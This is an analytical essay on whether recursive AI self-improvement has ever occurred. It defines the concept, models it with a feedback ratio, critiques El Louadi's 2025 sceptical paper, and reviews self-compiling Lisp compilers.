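# Has Recursive Self-Improvement Ever Occurred? The Record Since 1965 and the 2025 Argument That It Has Not

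## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and as unbounded

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence usually trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence. For decades the subject was mainly theoretical. AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models, and researchers have built programs that edit their own source code, so whether the process has already begun is now a question of fact.

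*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) finds no case of "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement" in sixty years. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on self-modifying AI agents, presents one such agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as a practical instance of recursive self-improvement in coding. Both claims can be true because the two phrases mean different things, so whether recursive self-improvement has occurred depends largely on how it is defined.

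### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

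The argument leaves out several steps between "could design even better machines" and an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the repetition is only implicit: one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each has to be better than its maker at AI research in particular. Even then, the gains could shrink with each machine until the series levels off. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that successive gains will be this large.

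The 1959 and 1965 versions of the argument also differ on where the process starts. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one. The 1965 version requires a far more capable machine. Nobody has built one, so nothing in the record so far can refute the conditional claim. The record can only show whether weaker machines have run the loop at all, and what happened to the gains when they did.

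### Better outputs, a better system, a better improver

"Self-improvement", without the "recursive", is a broad term for a system helping to make itself or its outputs better, whether or not it also gets better at making improvements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) fails to distinguish between very different ambitions.

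At the modest end of self-improvement, a chatbot drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. This may well produce a better answer, but it doesn't change the underlying system, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends.

The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it kept what it had learned. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) says, however, that this improvement took place within a fixed learning framework that people had designed. Getting better at chess did not make AlphaZero better at designing learning procedures, and its own procedure did not change during training. Yampolskiy cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for this arrangement, "non-recursive optimization", in which one component of a system does the optimising and a different component benefits.

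Recursive self-improvement closes that gap because the system, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better". The Darwin Gödel Machine is a candidate because it is a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the edits on programming benchmarks, so a gain in programming skill might also be a gain in the skill that makes the next edit. *Hyperagents* notes that earlier systems of this type depend on the scoring task being aligned with the skills that self-improvement requires. If the same design were scored on translating poetry, a rising score would not be evidence that the next edit will be better.

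Recursive self-improvement can involve more than a single program rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a loop that can run through a research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Yampolskiy is stricter. He calls joint work by human scientists and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, and he doubts that present-day research of that kind is self-improvement at all, because the scientists themselves do not improve. The definition at the start of this section includes a system "or its successor", so it covers a laboratory whose models help to build the next models. The scientists' labour then counts as an outside input, along with anything else the system does not supply itself, such as computing power, data or money.

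A deeper disagreement is over how well the loop has to work. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", counting cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Yampolskiy expects a true recursive self-improver to escape diminishing returns and make more substantial improvements over time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt Yampolskiy's scheme and conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached its top level. Ord would call a loop in which each gain is half the size of the last recursive self-improvement and Yampolskiy would not, even if they agreed on every fact about the loop. It is clearer to ask separately whether a loop exists and how far it goes.

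### Three senses of "unbounded"

How far it goes is where the word "unbounded" comes in, and people use it for at least three different things.

In one sense, unbounded self-improvement is growth without any limit, so that the system eventually passes every level anyone could name. No finite record could show this. Physics also limits such growth, and Yampolskiy reviews work on the ultimate limits of computation, which come from the speed of light and quantum noise, among other things. Ord spends most of his paper on the mathematics of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, but he is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. He expects such a curve to fit for a while and then flatten, as exponential growth does when it turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. We therefore learn nothing about AI from denying that its self-improvement is unbounded in this sense, since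 we could safely deny the same of the growth of bacteria.

The numbers in a finite record cannot by themselves rule out limitless growth, either. Suppose the gain in cycle *n* is 10 divided by *n* points, so the first cycle brings 10 points, the next 5 and the next 3.3. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the total eventually passes every bound, a property of this series that Ord uses in his proofs. The total grows slowly, reaching about 29 points after ten cycles, 52 after a hundred and 75 after a thousand.

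"Unbounded" can also mean that the gains do not shrink from cycle to cycle, where a cycle is one round in which a system produces an improvement and the improved system takes over the work. Observing enough cycles can provide evidence about this. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) offers world population as a cautionary example. Population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026. More recent projections cited in the paper have it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100. Likewise, a run of strong early cycles shows only that the gains have held up so far.

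Finally, a process may be unbounded because the task sets no limit in advance. An observer can judge this from the design, before the system has run. Checkers is bounded because researchers have solved the game, and a program that plays the solution cannot improve. A test of 200 problems is also bounded, since a system can solve at most 200. The opposite extreme is open-endedness, which *Hyperagents* defines as the continual invention of new, interesting and increasingly complex artifacts "without a fixed objective or predefined end".

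Chen and colleagues use the evaluator to distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. The evaluator is whatever determines that a change is an improvement, such as a test suite, a game's rules, a learned judge, or a person. Bounded self-refinement works against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement. They found that nearly all the work they surveyed was bounded.

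Whether a system's design is bounded does not determine how its gains change from cycle to cycle, and only the gains give people a number to debate. A system with an endless supply of new tasks can stop improving in its third cycle, while a system working on a finite test can make larger and larger gains until it runs out of problems.

### The feedback ratio

That number is the feedback ratio, *k*: the size of one cycle's gain divided by the size of the gain before it, with outside inputs held fixed. If *k* stays constant, the gains form a geometric series. Write *g* for the first gain and *N* for the number of cycles. Then

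total gain = *g* × (1 − *k*^*N*) / (1 − *k*)

except when *k* is exactly 1, where the total is simply *g* × *N*.

Suppose the first gain is 10 points on a logarithmic scale, where each 10-point gain doubles whatever the scale measures.

| *k* | Gain in the tenth cycle | Total after ten cycles | Total if the cycles never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 65 | 100 |
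| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 23.6 | 159 | no limit |

If *k* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20 points, which is two doublings, or a fourfold improvement. If *k* is 1, the system gains 10 points in every cycle, so it doubles each time. If *k* is 1.1, it has gained about 159 points after ten cycles, close to sixteen doublings, and the gains are still growing.

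A ratio below 1 can still produce a large improvement. At 0.9, the total approaches 100 points, or ten doublings, which is roughly a thousandfold improvement, even though each cycle adds less than the one before. It is hard to tell from the first few cycles whether the ratio is above or below 1. After three cycles, the totals for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are about 27, 30 and 33 points, and noise in a benchmark could easily hide differences that small.

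John von Neumann described a threshold in machine design before Good did. In passages that Zhang and colleagues quote, he argued that automata below a critical size can only build automata simpler than themselves, while above it the process can, "if properly arranged", become explosive. His threshold is easier to pass than *k* = 1 because it requires only that the offspring can exceed the parent. With *k* at 0.5, the offspring always exceeds the parent, but growth still comes to a halt.

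The value of *k* depends on the scale. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 has equal gains on a logarithmic scale, so *k* is 1. On an ordinary scale its gains are 1, 2 and 4, so *k* is 2. Thorstad similarly points out that steady exponential growth counts as acceleration only in absolute terms, not relative ones. Anyone who reports a feedback ratio therefore has to report the scale too. A percentage score on a test makes a poor scale because it stops at 100 even if the system keeps improving.

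*k* compares the progress made in one cycle of the loop with that made in the next, regardless of how long each cycle takes. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. In an example he takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, AI researchers running on computers take over the work of doubling computing speed. Each doubling makes them twice as fast, so if the first takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the model reaches infinite speed after four years, although *k* is 1 throughout on the logarithmic scale. Conversely, with *k* at 1.1, progress per year slows down if every cycle takes a fifth longer than the one before. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects even very fast growth to stop short of a mathematical singularity.

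### Why the outside inputs have to stay fixed

Suppose a laboratory's model gains 10 points in each of five cycles, and the laboratory doubles its staff and computing power each cycle. The raw ratio of each gain to the previous one is 1. It would also be about 1 if all the improvement had come from the added staff and computing power, and none from the model.

Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity roughly every two years, shows how large the error can be. Equal doublings are equal gains on a logarithmic scale, so the raw record suggests a ratio of 1. But Thorstad cites an economic study that found the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Firms maintained the pace of doubling by using more labour and capital, and with those held fixed, the gains would have shrunk.

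Yampolskiy applies the same rule to a single machine. A system that performs better because it has acquired more memory has not become better at improving itself. To count, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory rather than buy more of the old type. The rule separates what the system contributes from what somebody gives it, and an improvement in efficiency is the system's contribution. If a model learns to do the same work with half the computation, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, and the extra research labour comes from the self-improvement loop.

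Economists have a way of writing this down. Ord takes up a standard model of research in which the rate of progress is proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where *L* is research labour and *A* is the level of technology already reached. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Now let AI do all the research. Labour becomes computing power times the efficiency of the AI, and if *A* measures that efficiency and computing power stays constant, the rate of progress is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). Everything then turns on the two exponents. When λ is larger than β, percentage growth speeds up; when they are equal it holds steady; when β is larger it slows. In cycles of equal length on a logarithmic scale, those outcomes correspond to *k* above 1, at 1 and below 1.

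If computing power also grows, progress can accelerate even where β is the larger exponent, and the acceleration will look just like strong feedback. Rising inputs make *k* hard to estimate, but it would also be a mistake to conclude from them that *k* is low. A laboratory that spends more every year may be making up for weak feedback, or it may have strong feedback and be spending more because the returns are good.

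### Five questions for any case

A compiler, a chess program and an AI laboratory have little in common, but the same questions apply to each of them.

1. What does the system improve? It may be a single answer, or something that lasts. In a modern AI system the lasting parts are the base model, which is the trained neural network whose weights stay fixed unless someone trains it again, and the scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn the network into an agent. A system can also improve the chips it runs on, or the methods that produce its successor.

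2. Does the ability to improve rise? A higher score on the task answers this only where the task and the work of improvement call on the same skill.

3. Who or what is the evaluator? Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a system's unaided opinion of its own work, and they observe that the strength of the self-improvement researchers have demonstrated follows that ranking. It also matters whether the system can change the evaluator.

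4. Which outside inputs grow? Human work, computing power, data and money are the obvious ones. A new base model from another company is an outside input too, and an agent that scores higher after its developers install one has not improved itself.

5. How many cycles ran, and did the gains shrink? One cycle gives no value of *k* at all. Two give a single value, with no way of telling whether it would have held.

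## The 2025 argument that it has never occurred

Mohamed El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, wrote his November 2025 paper against two predictions of catastrophe from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that both depend on a chain of reasoning that goes back to Good and to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which machines improve themselves, become superintelligent, and turn out to have lethal goals. Much of the paper is about politics and economics, including his view that talk of extinction distracts the public from the power of a few companies. In the second section, he disputes the first step in the chain and claims that recursive self-improvement has never occurred.

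The 2025 argument is that the record contains "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. It has four supporting claims. The first is that every experiment designed to test the idea has produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles. The second is that people came up with all the major architectures of 2023 to 2025. The third is that scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, describe smooth progress. The fourth is that AI companies are spending more every year to gain less.

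### "Sustained, open-ended, autonomous"

He writes that no architecture has shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". Each adjective excludes something different, and he does not use the word "unbounded" here.

"Sustained" excludes a loop that stalls after a cycle or two, but El Louadi gives no minimum number of cycles. With a feedback ratio of 0.5, a loop makes 94% of its total improvement in its first four cycles. Ord would still call that recursive self-improvement, but El Louadi would not.

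"Open-ended" excludes any system that works towards a goal fixed in advance, such as a game-playing program, however strong it becomes, or a coding agent whose only measure of success is a fixed benchmark.

"Autonomous" is the hardest of the three to apply, because people wrote the first version of every program. El Louadi objects that people designed all the scaffolding for OpenAI's recent models, and that people defined what evolutionary and self-play systems could change and how to score the results. A strict reading would rule out even Good's ultraintelligent machine, since people would have to build the first one. A more useful test is whether people have to keep contributing for the gains to continue.

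A case has to meet all three conditions at once, so many cases could meet one or two of them even if none meets all three. El Louadi's abstract, however, says that nobody has observed "sustained recursive self-improvement", and his table of AI risks lists recursive self-improvement, without any qualifier, as unobserved. The claim in the table is much stronger than the original one. An agent that became better at improving itself for three cycles, on a fixed test and with some human help, would disprove the claim in the table but not the original.

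### The experiments that plateau

The claim that every experiment has plateaued is the most sweeping in the section and the least supported. Its only examples are OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to El Louadi, OpenAI marketed them as steps towards recursive improvement, but its technical reports show the gains levelling off after two to four extra reasoning steps. That is hard to reconcile with the chart OpenAI published when it introduced o1 in September 2024, in which accuracy on a competition mathematics exam kept rising as the model used more computation on each problem.

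Even if the gains did level off, the example would be irrelevant, because a reasoning step is not a cycle of self-improvement. When o1 thinks for longer, it may produce a better answer, but its weights don't change. The gains from longer thinking therefore don't show how quickly a model could improve itself.

For the general claim he relies on "McKenzie et al. (2025)", which he describes as an exhaustive review of recursive self-improvement claims in the deep-learning era. He quotes it as concluding that humans control the relevant choices at every stage. His reference list has no entry for McKenzie, and a search of arXiv found no match. It may be a real paper that he forgot to list, but until someone finds it, nobody can check which experiments it covered or what happened in them.

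In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read the full text of 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim that the procedure that proposes improvements has itself become better, and 23 of the 26 report some relevant comparison, usually favouring the new procedure. But only 4 studies gave the earlier and later procedures the same starting system and the same budget, which is how to tell whether the later procedure is better or just had a better system to work on.

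The audit found that dozens of research groups say they have seen something that El Louadi says nobody has seen, but very few of them have run the comparison that would prove it. Most of these claims are therefore untested, so they establish neither what the groups report nor El Louadi's "modest gains followed by a plateau". His plateau claim might still hold for learning systems in general, and the long record of self-play programs and of models trained on their own output is a better test of it than o1.

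### Who designed the architectures

El Louadi has better support for his claim that human researchers conceived the main advances of 2023 to 2025. His examples include models that look up documents before answering, models that handle images as well as text, and test-time compute, which is the extra computation that models like o1 use to answer a question. He adds that no frontier model has proposed, validated or deployed a new architectural paradigm of its own. This is good evidence that AI research in those years was not autonomous.

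It is weaker evidence that no loop was running, because a loop can consist of improvements much smaller than a new architecture. If each model cut the cost of training its successor by 2%, the cost would halve in about 34 cycles without a noticeable breakthrough. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose report El Louadi cites in his table, slightly reduced the cost of training the models it runs on.

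He also proposes an explanation for these plateaus. Deep learning adjusts a model to do well on an objective, and people choose both the objective and the data. Even an evolutionary system searches a space that people defined. He says the result is closer to conventional optimisation than to the open-ended redesign Good had in mind.

This explanation does not easily account for biological evolution, which Hall (2007) discusses in *Self-improving AI*. Evolution is also a search, and the number of possible next steps grows as it builds more complex structures. Hall says the reasoning used to explain why learning programs stall implies that evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, he infers that evolution has some mechanism that keeps the search manageable as complexity grows. Nobody has shown that today's AI systems have a similar mechanism, and possibly no machine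 has one yet. But a simple search rule fixed at the start does not guarantee a plateau.

### A loss curve that could not bend

The scaling argument rests on a chart of loss from 2012 to 2025. Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. The line labelled "Observed Loss Trajectory" falls steadily, while dashed lines show the much steeper drop that El Louadi associates with a fast take-off. Because observed loss never falls that steeply, he concludes that nothing like a take-off has begun.

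However, the blue line is not a plot of observations. He explains that he took the growth of training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, and converted it into predicted loss with a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Write *L* for loss, *C* for training compute and *t* for time. If loss falls as a power of compute, and compute grows exponentially, then

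*L* = *a* × *C*^(−α) and *C* = *C*₀ × *e*^(*gt*)

and substituting the second formula into the first gives

log *L* = constant − α*g* × *t*

which is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. The slope depends only on the exponent α and the growth rate *g*, and the actual performance of the models doesn't enter into it. Suppose an AI system had discovered a training method in 2024 that did the same job with a tenth of the computing power. Real losses would have dropped sharply, and the blue line would have continued exactly as before.

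El Louadi acknowledges that the straight line is "a direct mathematical consequence" of the input trends. But he then takes it as confirmation that progress depends entirely on resources that people allocate. He assumed that dependence in order to draw the line, so the chart cannot be evidence for or against self-improvement.

A chart of measured losses would be better, but a smooth curve would not settle the question even then. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as optimisation power, the effort going into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers what happens if both rise in proportion to the system's intelligence *I*:

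rate of growth = (*a* × *I* + *b*) / (*c* × *I* + *d*)

Here *a* × *I* is the system's own contribution to the work and *b* is everyone else's. If *c* is zero, so that improvement never gets harder, intelligence grows exponentially. If *c* is positive, the rate of growth settles at *a*/*c* and intelligence rises in a straight line. Benthall uses this to argue that an explosion is less likely than Bostrom thinks. This result also means a system could be doing more and more of the work of improving itself while an observer saw only steady progress.

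### Rising spending and a test with a ceiling

His other chart is about cost. El Louadi reasons that if AI systems were automating their own advancement, each further improvement should require less human effort and less computation. He reports that annual research and development spending instead rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

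An MMLU score is the percentage of questions a model gets right, so the yearly gains have to shrink as scores approach 100. Suppose the best models started with just under half of the questions right and eliminated 31% of their remaining errors every year. The yearly gains would be 16.1, 11.1, 7.6, 5.2 and 3.6 points, for a final score of about 92%. These numbers are an illustration fitted to his first and last values, not the actual results for each year, but they show that steady progress on this test would produce the decline he reads as diminishing returns.

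The spending half of the argument holds up better. At face value, a point on MMLU cost about $3 billion at the start of his period and $69 billion at the end, a twentyfold rise. If we count the share of errors removed instead of points, progress is the same each year and its cost rises about fivefold. That rise is much smaller, but it resembles the growing cost of keeping up with Moore's law. This is some evidence that any feedback from the models was weak.

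It shows little, though, because his spending figures come mainly from PitchBook and CB Insights, which track investment in companies, and the 2025 figure is a projection. Investors' money pays for much besides research. Strong feedback could also drive spending up. Testing the prediction requires knowing what a given improvement cost with the models' help and what it would have cost without that help, and neither number can be worked out from an industry's total spending.

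### Faster progress since 2024

Measurements of progress also cast doubt on El Louadi's claim of "no inflection point". Epoch AI, whose compute data he used, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that frontier capability, measured by an index combining results from many benchmarks, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A near-doubling of the growth rate is an inflection point in any ordinary sense, and it falls within the period he describes as having none.

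But the finding doesn't show recursion, because progress can speed up for many reasons. Test-time compute, which is on his own list of human inventions, arrived in the same period. A good new method can speed up progress for years while laboratories scale it up, even if no model helped discover it. Companies were also investing more money and computing power.

Attributing the change to a self-improvement loop would require showing that models did part of the research and that progress would have been slower with older models, given the same people, computing power and data. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence. A feedback ratio above 1 should make growth speed up repeatedly, whereas a single discovery tends to produce a single bend. The one bend in 2024 fits both explanations.

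### What sixty empty years are worth

Suppose El Louadi is nonetheless right that the record is empty. He argues that after sixty years of absence we should make "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe. This means multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each. The size of the update therefore depends on how surprising sixty empty years would be if the kind of self-improvement Good described were possible.

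Suppose someone starts out thinking that such a process is as likely to be possible as impossible. If it is impossible, sixty years without one are certain. If it is possible, the probability of sixty years without one depends on what it takes to start the process.

| What it takes to start the process, if it is possible | Probability of sixty empty years | Chance that it is possible, starting from 50% |
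|---|---|---|
| Any program will do, with a 5% chance each year | 0.046 | 4% |
| Any program will do, with a 1% chance each year | 0.55 | 35% |
| It needs researcher-level AI, which existed for the last three years, with a 5% chance in each | 0.86 | 46% |
| It needs researcher-level AI, which has not existed yet | 1 | 50% |

The probability in the top row is 0.95 multiplied by itself sixty times. Anyone who believed in 1965 that an ordinary program had a 5% chance of starting an intelligence explosion each year should have nearly abandoned that view by now. The odds in the bottom row do not change. They would stay the same even if the process were certain to start within a week of the first researcher-level AI, because that view also predicts sixty years without an intelligence explosion.

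Suppose we start by giving equal probability to three views: that any program can start the process (with a 5% chance each year), that only researcher-level AI can, and that nothing can. After sixty years in which the process never started and no researcher-level AI existed, the first view falls to about 2% and the other two rise to almost 49% each. The record nearly rules out one of the optimistic views but gives no evidence about which of the other two is right.

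To strengthen the inference, El Louadi describes the period as sixty years of concerted effort, with hundreds of billions of dollars "invested explicitly toward that end". The effort was much less continuous than this suggests. Hall recounts that automatic programming, the attempt to get computers to write their own code, was a strong subfield for AI's first 25 years, then languished, and had largely disappeared by 2007. If people seriously tried in only thirty of the sixty years, the probability in the top row rises from 0.046 to 0.21, and the final chance from 4% to 18%.

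How much we can infer from the absence of known cases also depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. An intelligence explosion would be hard to miss, so we can be confident that none has happened, and nobody in this debate disputes that. A weak loop that made its system slightly better at improving itself for a few cycles would be easy to miss, especially since few studies run the comparison that would reveal it. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, only 22% tested the results of two or more complete reruns of the loop, so most provide no way to tell a repeatable gain from a lucky one.

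### His answer to the threshold objection

The view in the bottom row of the table is close to what Good argued in 1965, since his intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task. El Louadi acknowledges that defenders of the hypothesis sometimes raise this objection, saying that take-off is merely a matter of reaching a critical level of capability. He answers that scaling laws undermine this defence because they describe smooth, predictable relationships between compute, data and performance across more than six orders of magnitude, with no phase transition so far.

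The problem with this answer is that a smooth change in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another. For example, if a research project takes a hundred steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the project 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will succeed 90% of the time. A smooth improvement of about five percentage points in reliability per step takes the model from almost useless to quite dependable. Real research allows for backtracking and repair, so the numbers would differ, but the example shows that a smooth loss curve is compatible with a threshold in research ability.

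A scaling law also describes what happens when people apply more compute and data to a fixed training method. Self-improvement would work largely by finding better training methods, or by earning or saving the resources to train models on a larger scale. Because a scaling law assumes that the method stays the same, it can't be used to predict whether a model is about to start changing the method.

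El Louadi concedes part of this in his conclusion. He writes that the finding of no inflection point uses data through 2025 and "doesn't rule out future acceleration". He still assigns a low probability to near-term catastrophe until someone produces concrete, replicable evidence of the capabilities it would require. It is reasonable to require such evidence from people who claim that a process has started. This requirement is less useful for estimating when one might start, which depends on how far current systems are from the threshold, if there is one.

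### Earlier sceptics

Others before him had reported the same absence of cases and drawn different conclusions from it. Hall wrote in 2007 that attempts to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had "met with consistent failure for half a century". The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, had listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study. In Hall's account, the programs that followed either learned from experience but only within a predefined area, or were general but "learned" only because people programmed them. The programs that came closest, Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO, appeared to work well for a time and then stopped making progress.

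Critics called the hope that a machine could do better the "bootstrap fallacy", and Hall granted that the experimental evidence so far supported them. He still concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, citing the scientific community as evidence. Individual scientists forget, age and become set in their ways, but science as a whole has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn, and it has improved its own methods. Hall argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

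His view is thus an early version of the threshold argument, with a high threshold. An average human mind might fall just short of it, so unlimited feedback could begin only once there was a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any take-off to be slower than others had imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. AI companies now use their models to write code, so one of his reasons for expecting a long wait no longer holds.

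Eight years later, Yampolskiy reported that recursive self-improvement was still "a purely theoretical concept", with no working software known to exist. He went further than Hall by calling even its possibility unproven. In his view, the fundamental open problem was whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one. To illustrate how self-improvement stalls, he imagined running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. It might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. These hypothetical figures give a feedback ratio of about 0.15. The writer Ted Chiang later made a similar comparison with compilers.

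François Chollet, an AI researcher, is often grouped with these sceptics because of his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, but his position is quite different from El Louadi's. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence is situational, that a brain is one piece of a system including the body, other people and culture, and that our environment is currently the bottleneck. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He says it typically does not explode because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, and he gives science as his main example. By his account, recursive self-improvement has occurred many times but has not led to an explosion.

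*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) includes a simulation that illustrates how much a bottleneck can matter. The simulated agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, and a more intelligent agent chooses better ones. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as a physical experiment might. The landscapes it searched also differed somewhat between the two cases, and the model is too simple to predict actual dates. Still, the simulation shows why better judgement alone may not make research much faster if experiments are slow.

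In a published reply to Chollet's essay, Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected to its use of the No Free Lunch theorem, which he considers trivial. Under the theorem, no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied at greater length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and one of his points also applies to the 2025 paper. He wrote that recursive self-improvement is only one input into how quickly AI can gain capability, and that Go programs had just improved at an impressive speed without anything he would call a self-improving AI. If he is right, progress could be fast even if no self-improvement loop has ever run. El Louadi needs progress to be slow to conclude from the empty record that near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

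### The paper that leans the other way

Five weeks before the sceptical paper, El Louadi himself had taken much of the opposite side in a preprint with Ben Romdhane, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). They discuss *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with much more sympathy. They describe Good's explosion as one piece of code recursively improving the next, and say in the first version that this stage "appears to have already been reached".

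The paper's reason is that the engineers behind models like ChatGPT don't know precisely how the networks produce their answers. That doesn't support the claim, because people can fail to understand a system that has never improved itself, and they can understand how a compiler speeds up its own code. A page later, the paper says that no one can observe a capacity for autonomous self-improvement in any present architecture, so it contradicts itself on the main point.

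El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also reject the inference on which the November paper depends. They write in their conclusion that the lack of empirical confirmation so far does not rule out humanity's displacement by AI. They also note that Bostrom's book cites a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. On that estimate, the dashed lines in the November chart, which ends in 2025, show a take-off that Bostrom did not predict for those years.

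The sceptical paper's arguments have to be judged on their merits, whether or not its author changed his mind. But the two papers are not simply an earlier and a later view, because El Louadi and Ben Romdhane posted a third version of theirs on 30 November 2025, the date on the sceptical paper.

There is no known published reply to the sceptical paper. Luuk, whose appendix surveys critiques of the intelligence explosion, does not cite the paper. Those critiques mostly concern doubtful assumptions about growth, bottlenecks, theoretical limits on self-improvement, and how people argue about catastrophic risk. None of these topics covers an argument from the historical record.

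## Self-compiling compilers and computer-designed chips

Programs were operating on their own code before Good published his argument. A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into machine code, the numerical instructions a processor carries out. An interpreter instead reads the source code and performs each step as it reaches it, which is slower because it has to analyze the text again every time the program runs. Since a compiler is itself a program with source code, it can translate its own source, a process programmers call bootstrapping.

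### The Lisp compiler that compiled itself

Around 1961, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a compiler at MIT for Lisp, a programming language designed for AI research. They wrote it in Lisp and used the Lisp interpreter to run it on its own source code. Compiling it took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090 mainframe because most of the compiler was still running in the slow interpreter. They saved the compiled version so that nobody would have to repeat this step.

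In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen quotes a memo in which Hart and Levin call their Lisp compiler the first to have compiled itself while running in an interpreter. Olsen adds that Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might also have a claim to being first. According to the memo, a compiled function could be expected to run about 40 times as fast as an interpreted one. That is more than five doublings in a single cycle, which on a chart would look like the start of explosive growth.

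But Olsen attributes the size of the gain to the interpreter, which was not especially efficient. With a better interpreter, the same compiler would have produced a smaller gain. The 40-fold figure therefore reflects how slow the interpreter was and can't be used to predict the next gain, which is zero if the same source is compiled again.

### Why the third build changes nothing

Suppose a team has an old compiler and writes the source code for a new one that produces faster machine code. The team then builds the new compiler three times from the same source.

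1. The old compiler translates the new source. The result uses the new methods, so the programs it compiles will be fast. But it runs slowly itself, because the old compiler produced its machine code. Say it needs 100 seconds to compile the new source.

2. This slow program compiles the same source again. The result uses the same methods, and now its own machine code is fast too. It needs only 50 seconds.

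3. The fast program compiles the source once more. The result is an identical file, which also needs 50 seconds.

The last two files match because the slow and fast programs that produced them both apply the translation method described in the new source code to that same source code. The programs differ only in speed, which doesn't affect their output. The first self-compilation doubles the compiler's speed and the next adds nothing, so the feedback ratio, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 0. Yampolskiy's imagined compiler still gained a little on its second pass, unlike an ordinary bootstrap, in which each pass starts again from the same source.

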